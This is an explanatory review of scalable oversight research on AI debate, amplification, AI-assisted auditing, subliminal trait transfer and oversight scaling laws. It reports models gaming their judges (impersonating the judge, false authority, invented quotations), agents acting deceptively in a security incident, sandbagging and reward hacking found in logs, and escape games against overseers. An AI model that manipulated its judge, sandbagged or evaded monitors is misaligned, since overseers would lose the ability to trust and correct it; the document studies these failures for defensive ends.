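*Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, describes tests in which people debated physics questions before human judges. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and deciding later what it had meant. To counter these, the researchers introduced cross-examination, which lets a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that doesn't know which part of the argument came up next. This restores some of the independence found in amplification, because the copy can't adjust its story to fit the rest of the debate, which it can't see.

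They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments for a false conclusion in which only a few steps are wrong and neither debater knows which. Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large number from cryptography. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but finding its factors is far harder. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but would have to factor the number to say which, and dividing the ranges further doesn't help.

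If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it. The other 99% of the time, every step the judge checks is right, so these checks can't distinguish the argument from an honest one of the same length.

Barnes and Christiano could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they studied. The dishonest debater picks a relevant subclaim that would probably be true if the answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then treats the subclaim as established and repeats the process. Eventually the argument contains enough substantial false claims to support a false answer, and the debater doesn't need to know which claims are false.

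The researchers concluded that debate may only be able to verify arguments that are small enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that it would take many flaws to make them wrong. They think the same limit could apply to iterated amplification, where a person combining a thousand replies would be no better than a debate judge at spotting the wrong one.

### Betting on the opponent's doubts

The 2018 theory avoided this problem by giving the debaters enough computation to find any flaw. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) covers debates in which the honest side has limited computation. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, point out that the 2023 method burdens the debaters with writing out the full argument in a form that people can judge. For a large software change, this would mean documenting how and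 why every part of the code works.

Their own protocol keeps the short path but gives the debaters different jobs. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true. Alice then picks one and bets that Bob's probability is too low or too high. They divide that subclaim in turn, until they reach one that a person can judge. In the last round, Alice's reward is:

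reward = direction × (verdict − Bob's probability)

The direction is +1 if she bet that the probability was too low and −1 if she bet that it was too high. The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. Bob loses whatever Alice gains.

Suppose Alice offers four subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 75% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and bets that 75% is too low, she can expect to earn nothing:

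0.75 × (1 − 0.75) + 0.25 × (0 − 0.75) = 0

Bob did not have to find the flaw. But if all four subclaims are true and Alice knows it, the same bet earns her 0.25 every time, so Bob also loses if he doubts a sound argument. In longer debates, Alice can earn smaller rewards along the way by spotting where Bob's probability for a claim disagrees with his probabilities for its parts.

An honest Alice can win reliably only if she can answer every subclaim correctly and her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the parts cause only a small doubt about the whole. If each subclaim has at most an ε chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ × ε chance of changing, where ρ is a fixed number.

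The researchers give the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies found effective. Critics would have to overturn a quarter of the favorable studies to eliminate the majority, so ρ is 4. In a chain of 100 steps that all have to be right, ρ is 100. Even if errors were independent, a 1% chance of error in each step would leave only a 37% chance that every step was right.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that the protocol will reject some correct arguments because they are unstable. Bob can still beat a dishonest Alice without stability, so they need it only to make the method useful. But many proofs and engineering arguments are long chains, so an honest Alice would need to find a stable argument for the same conclusion.

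Bob also needs somewhat more computation than Alice, and the amount grows so quickly with the number of subclaims that each step can have only a few. The guaranteed reward for honesty is only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With a ρ of 4 and three levels, that is 1/256, which a developer would have to detect amid the noise of ordinary training.

The proof's original main theorem was wrong, so the researchers published a corrected definition of stability in July 2026. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou describe the first full attempt to train language models with the protocol, on reasoning about long texts. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory, but they present the outcome as a failure of incentives.

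### Training against a judge, with and without an opponent

Simpler forms of debate have done better in training. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), training models to debate helped judges reach the right verdict. But the debaters had to defend the wrong answer half the time, so the experiment could not show whether debate leads a model to give better answers of its own.

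Kenton and colleagues tested this in August 2026. They trained a model of the same class as Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. On its own, the judge solved about 67% of the problems held back for testing. The model in training started slightly below that rate but soon exceeded it.

One model played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. Both could reason privately first. The judge then read the exchange and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25. In the baseline, ordinary AI feedback, the judge saw Alice's solution with no critique.

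The baseline improved briefly, but then Alice learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained comments impersonating the judge or Bob. Alice also wrote with false authority, skipped steps, and declared problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating Alice's steps and accepting unjustified claims. The judge itself had not changed, so its evaluations changed because of what Alice had learned to write.

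The researchers measured the hacking by the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. In the baseline, this correlation fell steadily while Alice's reward rose. With Bob's critiques, it stayed stable much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of collapsing.

Accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.63% with the judge alone, 74.74% with debate and 77.30% with correct answers, which gives the share of the gap that debate recovered:

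(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 45%

A gain of two points is modest, but comparing peaks makes the baseline look better than it would be in practice. The researchers located each peak using the correct answers, which a developer would not have on the tasks that debate is meant for. A developer who trained the baseline for too long would end up with a much worse model but could not detect this from the reward, which would be higher.

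Part of the delay in hacking could come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a learning rate four times lower and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Another experiment suggests that the arguments themselves matter. When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its evaluation to fewer than 50 words, the baseline hacked it sooner. Adding one critique helped, and letting Alice reply to the critique helped more, bringing her accuracy nearly back to the level of debate with the ordinary judge.

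Debate training also overcame instructions to mislead. In some runs, Alice's prompt included an instruction to give wrong answers. Alice followed it at first, sometimes revealing it by writing "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Later in training, Alice ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because correct solutions won more often. However, the baseline also recovered from this prompt, and a learned tendency to mislead might be harder to correct than a prompted one.

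### Why the critic needed a word limit

Bob had an incentive to hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. If Bob wins regardless of whether Alice's solution is right, her reward no longer depends on its correctness. Kenton and colleagues report that her accuracy collapsed, so they penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

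The limit stabilised training but did not make Bob honest. His standard instructions were to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often did, but later he rarely conceded because he was rewarded only when Alice lost. He pointed out steps she had actually skipped, but he also complained about ambiguous wording and used bold text and capitals. With the weakened judge, he invented quotations from her solution.

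The researchers accept some of this, since they plan to keep only Alice's first answer and discard Bob. They compare him to a defence lawyer who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. They worry more that a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain, in which case the limit also keeps Alice's mistakes from being exposed.

The judge may be the main obstacle to better critiques. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob using the correct answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The judge's votes may have been too noisy to learn from, or the judge may have changed its verdict too rarely.

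Another team ran a similar experiment at about the same time, and its critic did exploit the judge. The critic attacked correct solutions in strong, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a version where the solver could reply, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer respond. The solver's accuracy rose anyway, presumably because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted.

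Kenton and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the difficulty of the problems. The other team's model had nearly mastered its easier problems before training began, so the team had to limit the model's reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. That limit also allowed critiques much longer than 150 words. In both experiments, though, the critic tried to hack the judge. Kenton and colleagues regard this as the default outcome of training with debate unless the developer restricts the players.

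Whether the critic needs to be trained is less clear. When Kenton and colleagues used a fixed critic in early runs, debate did no better than the baseline. Another group imitated training by generating many attempts and keeping the highest-scoring ones. It found that critiques helped, but also optimising the critic added little.

### When an untrained critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested debate without any training. A strong model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and the same model, acting as a critic, agreed or disagreed with it. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was correct. In the comparison condition, the proposer defended its solution with no critic.

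The table shows how much the critic improved the judge. The score is an average over correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything does badly.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) |
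| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) |

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. Elasky and colleagues found that the critic in these pairs was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at making this distinction, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it.

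The successful pairs were also the most capable, so it is unclear from five pairs whether these conditions matter separately from general ability. A later post by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, adds a set of mathematics problems and describes the requirement more simply, as a minimum level of capability in the judge.

Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further replies made no measurable difference. A reply did help the weakened judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, possibly because their critic had learned to make false accusations, which Alice could then correct. An untrained critic hasn't practiced fooling a particular judge, so its objections are more likely to be sincere.

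### People and models as judges

Experiments with human judges had given mixed results before 2026. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) published a larger test in October, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In five experiments, they collected 507 human judgements about scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research.

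Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had to defend one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. The share of correct answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other participants questioned a single copy, which might be defending either statement. Their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

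Debate clearly helped, but 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Participants in that experiment also had more room to improve than those with a single adviser, because they had started below chance. Combining several people's answers, with more weight given to confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the debate in a group added nothing to the gain from reading it.

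The model judges answered the same questions, and their results varied widely.

| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% (could be chance) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% (could be chance) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% (could be chance) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% (could be chance) |
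| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Most of these models could already answer the questions correctly, so a debate could do little to improve their answers, and it gave a copy of Opus three turns to argue them out of correct ones. Gemma, the smallest model in the table, lost almost all of its correct answers.

The researchers also used instructions to give some models false beliefs about a topic. Claude Sonnet 4 usually kept these beliefs, and its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% to 20%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change their minds if they heard good reasons.

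Using more model judges did not help much either. In groups of three copies of Sonnet, the only judge with the correct answer gave it up 26% of the time during discussion, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it 18% of the time. The pattern seemed to reverse in groups of different models, though with three judges the difference between the two kinds of group could be due to chance.

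### Why the experiments disagree

The findings disagree partly because judges differ in what information they lack. Elasky and colleagues note that earlier debates worked well when the debaters could quote from a passage the judge could not see, and less well when everyone could read it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their human participants knew little about the topics, whereas most of the models had probably been trained on the relevant facts.

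A critic seems to help most when it is more able than the judge, but not so far ahead that the judge can't check what it says. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to Opus 4.5 in ability to benefit, and Gemma too far below it. People don't fit this pattern well, since they were probably further behind Opus on these topics than any of the models were and still improved.

The comparison between debate and a single adviser also depends on how sides are assigned. Carro and colleagues made one debater defend a falsehood in every debate, and made their single adviser defend a falsehood half the time. In the experiments by Kenton and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, the first model defended its own answer. An adviser that can argue for its own answer is more useful, so debate is compared with a stronger baseline.

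The studies also measure different things. Carro and colleagues and Elasky and colleagues scored the judge's verdicts, while Kenton and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the model being trained gave better answers. The two don't always improve together. In the other team's training experiment, the solver improved while the judge got worse. A judge can also do well against untrained debaters but fail against debaters that thousands of training steps have optimized to exploit its weaknesses.

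The two training experiments that improved a model's own answers both used mathematics problems with a definite answer, which a judge can at least try to work out. On the transit question, Bob could always find a neighbourhood that lost its bus stop or a cost estimate that might prove too low, and the judge would have to decide how much each objection mattered. A true but minor criticism could persuade the judge as easily as a false one did in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues suggest extending debate to tasks like this, using a more powerful model that plays no part in the training as a substitute for correct answers.

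## What do the methods cost in human work, computation and reliance on the model?

The methods are easier to compare if a developer could measure each trade-off. Human work is the number of minutes people spend per label, counting each comparison or reward as one label. Computation is the number of model calls per label. Reach is the hardest task on which an experiment has shown the method working. Reliance on the model's prior is harder to measure. A developer could give a model a false belief, run the method with and without that belief, and count how many labels change. The experiments so far have no such test in common, so the table describes what would go wrong instead of giving a number.

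| Method | Human minutes per label | Hardest task reached | If the model's prior is wrong | Model calls per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification with a human decomposer | Minutes per decomposition, but near zero per label once a model imitates the person | Counting links between points in a 64-point network, with a program in the person's place | A wrong reply to a subquestion enters the label, and later rounds build on it | 6 to 20 in the 2018 experiment, because the model and the imitator each made 3 to 10 |
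| Recursive summarising | About 2 for a short passage and 3 to 5 in general, because nobody reads the book | Summarising novels, at human quality for about 5% of books | Details the model remembers replace the book's own, and a labeller who reads only summaries may not notice | 2 for a book's first passage, over 200 for the final summary, which needs the whole tree |
| Prompt distillation | Under a second, because one prompt serves every label | Whatever the model can already do with the prompt | Misreadings of the prompt go straight into the labels | 1, because each answer is a label |
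| Constitutional AI | Near zero for harm, because people write only the principles | Choosing the less harmful reply, which people can also do | A mistaken idea of harm affects every label | 3 per comparison (two answers and a verdict), 9 per revised answer |
| Assisted human rating | About 20 in a study with web research, because a person still judges every answer | Finding bugs in code written for realistic requests | People accept more of the model's mistakes | 2 for an answer and a critique, 50 or more for repeated fact-checks |
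| Debate | None with a model judge, 2 to 3 for a person to read 600 words | Competition-style mathematics with a weaker judge | Nobody challenges a mistake that both debaters share | 10 (a solution, a critique and eight votes) |

Some of the figures for human time depend on how many labels share the same work. Wu and colleagues timed their labellers on short passages. Reading a passage took about 2.5 minutes, and comparing two summaries of it took another 1.5. They usually collected three comparisons per passage, so sharing the reading time reduced the average to 1.8 minutes per comparison. Writing a summary took 6.5 minutes, including the reading. A comparison takes less time but also contains much less information, less than one bit against potentially thousands for a written summary. Even so, reinforcement learning on comparisons had a clearer advantage over imitation when the researchers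 measured both by human time.

In prompt distillation, almost all the human work goes into writing the prompt. If somebody spends eight hours on a manual and the model uses it to answer 100,000 questions, that is 0.3 seconds of human work per label. Amplification could require similarly little human time per answer. None of the 2018 tasks needed more than 24,000 decompositions. If a person took five minutes over each, the work would take 2,000 hours, or about a third of a second for each of 20 million answers. Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more decompositions.

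Constitutional AI took more human work than the table suggests. The harm labels required almost no human time, but people made all the helpfulness comparisons, which were 43% of all comparisons. In Bai and colleagues' first stage, each revised answer took nine calls to the model: one for the original answer and two for each of the four rounds of critique and revision.

Debate adds little computation to ordinary AI feedback. In the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, the baseline needed nine calls per solution, eight of them to the judge. Adding a critique raised the total to ten, and a rebuttal would raise it to eleven. Slower learning was a bigger drawback than the extra computation.

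Assisted rating saves the least human time, and the main argument for it is accuracy. Earlier work tested this kind of help on multiple-choice questions about short science fiction stories. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), which introduced CriticGPT, applied it to code that a model had written for realistic requests. Of the rows in the table, this one is probably the closest to everyday work.

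### The price of a full tree

Decomposition gets expensive quickly. Suppose a model splits every question into five subquestions, and does this for six levels. Counting one call for each question in the tree, including the original, the total is:

1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 + 15,625 = 19,531 calls

If each subquestion depends on the reply to the previous one, and each call takes ten seconds, one answer takes more than two days.

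Iterated amplification avoids most of this by training after each level. In any one round, a question needs one call to split it and combine the replies, and five calls to answer the parts:

6 rounds × 6 calls = 36 calls

But the 36 calls produce only one training example in each of the six rounds, and a model needs a great many examples. With a million questions per round, the developer makes 36 million calls before the final model exists. The same number of calls would run the full tree on about 1,840 questions. If training uses as much computation again as generating the data, as it roughly did in the 2018 experiment, the break-even point rises to about 3,700 questions. Training therefore makes sense for a company that answers millions of questions a day, because each new question then takes a single call, but a city with one transit system to choose would do better to run the tree.

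Distillation removes the record of how an answer was reached. Wu and colleagues' system keeps its tree of summaries, so a person who doubts a fact in the summary of a novel can trace it through the lower summaries to the original passage. Iterated amplification discards the tree after training. A user could still ask the trained model to split the question and answer the parts, but those answers would not show how the model reached its direct answer.

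Mistakes are also harder to correct in a distilled model than in the full tree. If a reply at the bottom of the tree is wrong, a developer can correct it and rerun the six questions above it. The developer would have to retrain the distilled model to fix the same mistake, which might affect its other answers. The distilled model is also usually somewhat weaker than the full tree, as with AlphaGo Zero.

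A compromise is to run a small tree on top of the trained model. Two levels of splitting take 31 calls and leave a partial record, in which a person can read the 25 replies at the lowest level. Being able to read those replies does not guarantee that they are right, because the same model wrote all of them.

### How often the judge has to look

Calls to a model are cheap compared with an expert's time, so a developer might accept a very long debate if the judge had to read little of it. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) work out how much the judge must read. Their measure, debate query complexity, is the smallest number of bits (single yes-or-no values) that a judge has to inspect, in the problem or the transcript, to be sure of the right verdict.

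Take a calculation made up of about a million simple logical steps, each with two inputs. Alice writes down the result of every step. Bob either accepts the calculation or names one step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's choice, which takes 20 bits because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and then reads Alice's result for that step and its two inputs, which takes three more. In general:

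bits inspected ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

The judge reads 23 bits out of a million. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit.

No protocol can do much better than this when the answer depends on the whole problem. If a judge inspects b bits, choosing each one based on those already seen, at most 2ᵇ different bits can affect the judge's decision. If the answer depends on each of a million input bits, the judge must inspect at least 20 of them. Letting the judge choose at random does not help in the case the researchers care about most.

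The same method applies to the judge's own reasoning. If judging a debate takes a long computation, Alice can write out that computation and Bob can point to a mistake in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to prove that, for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of bits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically with the problem's size.

This is a strong result about human effort, but a much weaker one about the total resources required. Alice still has to write a million entries, and the measure ignores the length of the transcript. The result also assumes that both debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob always finds the mistake if there is one. With an obfuscated argument, Bob could not point to the flaw, and the judge would have nothing to inspect.

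Bits are also a poor measure of a person's time. Of the 23 in the example, 20 only specify where the judge should look, so the judge has one thing to assess. That takes a second in the example, but on the transit question it might mean deciding whether a projected cost is realistic, which could take an engineer a week. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as an oracle that answers particular questions, and looks for protocols that consult it rarely. A consultation is closer than a bit to what a developer pays for, but someone would still have to work out what each one costs.

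### A bill for AI-assisted review

In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of how a large group of AI agents had behaved during a security incident. Three people worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. Semafor estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 typical novels. At the 12 hours per book that Wu and colleagues' labellers needed, reading them would take one person about 60 years of full-time work.

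METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used about $400,000 of model time, which OpenAI supplied as free credits. This came to around $300 per transcript, or a little over $3 for each hour of human reading it replaced. The investigators also needed OpenAI to raise their limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Most outside investigators could not count on getting free credits or a higher limit.

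The money paid for over a thousand pages of analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed whole trees of further agents. This is close to amplification with a person at the top. The investigators had trouble spot-checking the work because excerpts made little sense without a lot of context, and the agents' reports were long, hard to follow and often didn't highlight what mattered. In practice, the investigators deferred substantially to the agents.

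METR gives three reasons to be wary of the result. The agents made mistakes that took time to notice, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft figure and inventing differences between two datasets, so there are probably others. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. One failed to say clearly that an agent had done something malicious and deceptive. Another agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first account might have been too harsh. Finally, GPT-5.6 Sol was itself among the models under investigation. The investigators didn't catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have.

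They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors. They also say that without AI, the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time they had. I see this as a trade of reliability for speed.

Using models to review logs also creates work, because people have to follow up false alarms. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ran several models over agent logs that human reviewers had already labelled. With the false-alarm rate set at 5%, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. If 100 logs out of 10,000 contained sandbagging, an auditor with these rates would flag 80 of them, along with 495 logs that contained none. At 20 minutes per log, a person would need about 190 hours to check the flagged logs, compared with over 3,300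 hours to read all 10,000, but would miss the other 20 cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that such auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case.

OpenAI faced the same problem with its automated code reviewer. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say that a comment on somebody's code is worth making only if this is positive:

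value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a real bug saves a programmer an hour, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. A comment that is 60% likely to be right then saves 18 minutes on average, while one that is 25% likely to be right loses ten. OpenAI therefore let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. For the automated checks it uses in training, the company accepts more false alarms in order to miss fewer problems, because no person has to read the complaints and false alarms do less harm.

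The reviewer itself can run with fairly little computation. Using a small fraction of the tokens it took to write the code, it found a large share of the serious bugs that people had already confirmed. But as its token budget shrank, its performance fell faster on model-written code than on human-written code. The test also could not count bugs that nobody had found.

### What laboratories use

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) state in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that there is "no documented case" of frontier laboratories using scalable oversight protocols in production. The laboratories' accounts support this claim for some methods but contradict it for others.

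AI feedback is the clearest counterexample, if it counts as one. Anthropic wrote in January 2026 that it had trained Claude models with Constitutional AI since 2023 and that the constitution now played an even more central role. Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations and rank possible responses, all of which the company says can be used to train later models. Anthropic does not say how much of the training signal comes from these rankings.

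People still do some of the work. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers who choose between responses and test the model for safety, as well as synthetic data from other models. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human preference data among the material for the later stages of training.

Distillation is also routine. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes laboratories that train a large model, keep it internal, and use its output to improve the models they release. This is only the distillation half of iterated amplification. The better answers come from a larger model, so nobody has to coordinate copies of the current one.

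Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's AI code reviewer checks every code change proposed inside the company and, as of October 2025, more than 100,000 a day from outside. It comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by OpenAI's coding agent, and 46% of those comments lead the author to alter the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. The team says CriticGPT, an earlier research prototype, was not suitable for deployment. The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs. In a talk, Trębacz called the work "scalable oversight in practice".

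None of these accounts describes training a released model by debate, recursive reward modelling or the full cycle of iterated amplification. Bodkin and colleagues' statement therefore holds for those protocols, although laboratories disclose so little about training that they could have used one without reporting it. The statement is too broad as a claim about everything researchers call scalable oversight.

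Bodkin and colleagues could reply that AI feedback mostly covers things people can judge themselves, while their definition concerns systems that may outperform their supervisors. That is a fair point about harmlessness labels, but it is less convincing for code review. They also say they know of no literature on scaling human oversight to large volumes of AI output such as code, and OpenAI built its reviewer to address that problem.

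They worry more about whether anybody still understands the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues want independent auditors to pick out pieces of work and have the people responsible explain them without AI help. OpenAI's figures don't show whether people understand their code, because an author who changes code after a comment may have understood the bug, or may have passed the comment to the coding agent and accepted the fix. Trębacz and colleagues themselves warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

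## Does oversight hold when each model helps to train the next?

The argument that iterated amplification stays safe over many rounds works by induction, like a proof that a whole row of dominoes will fall because the first one falls and each one knocks over the next. It has three premises:

1. The first overseer, a person, is trustworthy.
2. Amplification preserves trustworthiness. If the person and the current model are both trustworthy, so is the team they form.
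3. Distillation preserves it too. If the team is trustworthy, so is the model that learns to imitate it.

If all three hold, every later model is trustworthy, including models whose work no person could judge. If amplification or distillation fails in any round, the argument no longer guarantees anything about later models.

"Trustworthy" could mean that a model gives correct answers or that it tries to do what people want. Christiano's goal is the second. He has said that iterated amplification should stop a model from causing a catastrophe on purpose, but does not aim to rule out catastrophic mistakes. The two goals are still connected, because a well-meaning model can help people find its mistakes, while a model with other aims has a reason to hide them.

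The premises also have to hold in every round. If amplification and distillation each had a 99% chance of preserving trustworthiness, ten rounds would contain 20 such steps, and the chance that all of them preserved it would be 82%. After 50 rounds it would be 37%. Real training is continuous, so there is no obvious number of rounds to use.

### How a small error rate grows

Suppose a model splits each question into two subquestions and repeats this for six levels, which leaves 64 questions at the bottom. If it gets each of these wrong 1% of the time, independently, and nobody checks the answers, the chance that all 64 are right is:

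0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.53

Ten levels would produce 1,024 questions at the bottom, and the chance of answering them all correctly would be about 1 in 30,000. A 99% chance with six levels would require the model to get no more than about one bottom question in 6,400 wrong.

Iterated amplification never runs the whole tree, but errors can grow as fast as if it did. If a model is right 99% of the time, a team that needs two correct replies from it is right 98% of the time. A model that copies the team perfectly is just as accurate, so the next team is right 96% of the time. After six rounds, accuracy falls to 53%. If each distillation introduced a further 1% of errors, accuracy would fall to 28%.

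How much a wrong reply affects the final answer depends on the question. If the 64 questions each ask for an equal part of a transit system's cost, overestimating one part by 10% raises the total by less than 0.2%. But if they ask whether each of 64 sections of tunnel is safe, one wrong reply can reverse the verdict. The calculation above applies to questions like the one about the tunnel, which lack the stability that Brown-Cohen and colleagues require for their debate protocol.

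Redundancy can correct many of these errors. Having three copies of the model answer each bottom question and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate from 1% to about 0.03%, if the copies' errors are independent. The chance that all 64 answers are right then rises to 98%. With one copy and a checker that corrected nine errors in ten, the chance would be 94%.

Voting in every round could even reverse the growth in errors. If a team needs two replies and distillation is perfect, errors shrink each round when the model's initial error rate is below about 20%, and grow despite the voting when it is higher.

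These repairs fail when copies make the same mistakes. Suppose half of the 1% error rate comes from questions every copy gets wrong in the same way. Three votes per question would then give a 72% chance that all 64 answers are right, and a thousand votes would raise it only to 73%. A checker based on the same model would probably miss those errors too, and the next model would train on them as if they were correct.

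Using models from different companies may not help much, since the two that Shi and colleagues tested tended to fail on the same items. Help from a model also made people's mistakes more like the model's. A developer who wants people to catch shared errors therefore has to have them make some judgements without that help, which reduces the amount of human work saved.

### Traits that pass through harmless data

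The premise about distillation has another weakness, even if every training answer is correct. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed GPT-4.1 nano to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers. They removed any reply that contained anything other than numbers and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the rest. When they asked this copy for its favourite animal, it chose the owl over 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

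Harmful traits also passed from one model to another through the numbers. The researchers used a model that had become malicious after fine-tuning on insecure code, and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. A copy trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, for example by recommending violence. Copies trained on numbers from ordinary models did so less than 1% of the time.

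The effect depended on the two models having the same starting point. Training a model from a different family on numbers from GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on the trait, and neither did putting the numbers in a prompt without training.

A very simple model shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a model's output is w · x, where x is the input and w is a list of adjustable weights. The teacher and student both start with the weights w₀, and the teacher then acquires a trait that changes its weights to w₀ + d. On any input, their outputs now differ by d · x. One small training step, of size η, moves the student's weights by η(d · x)x to reduce this difference. The movement in the direction of the trait is proportional to:

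η(d · x)² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves towards the trait or stays where it is, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks when the steps are small enough. The guarantee does not apply if the student starts from different weights.

Iterated amplification normally meets this condition, because the model in training and the copies that help to produce its answers come from the same network. The copies can pass on only the harmful traits they already have. But if a harmful trait appeared in one round, a person could read all the training answers, find nothing wrong, and still train the next model to have it. Starting each generation from a separately trained network should reduce the risk, but would require much more computation.

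### A chain of overseers

An overseer with good intentions still has to be capable enough to catch a model that is trying to evade it. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a game between an overseer, called the Guard, and a usually more capable model, called Houdini. They had many pairs of models play each game and gave every model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. The ratings predict the result:

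probability that the Guard wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

The researchers then compared these ratings with the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two models' replies, as a rough measure of general ability. They expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model could play at all, then rise in a straight line, and level off once there was nothing left to learn. A simple counting game roughly followed this pattern. The main experiments used four games that more closely resembled oversight.

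| Game | What the Guard has to do | How skill changes in more capable models | Estimated success of the best chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote to find the one killer among them | Both sides improve, but the villagers improve faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right after three rounds | The judge improves and the debaters stay about the same | 51.7% |
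| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault that Houdini has put in a program | Houdini improves faster | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | The Guard improves and Houdini stays about the same | 9.4% |

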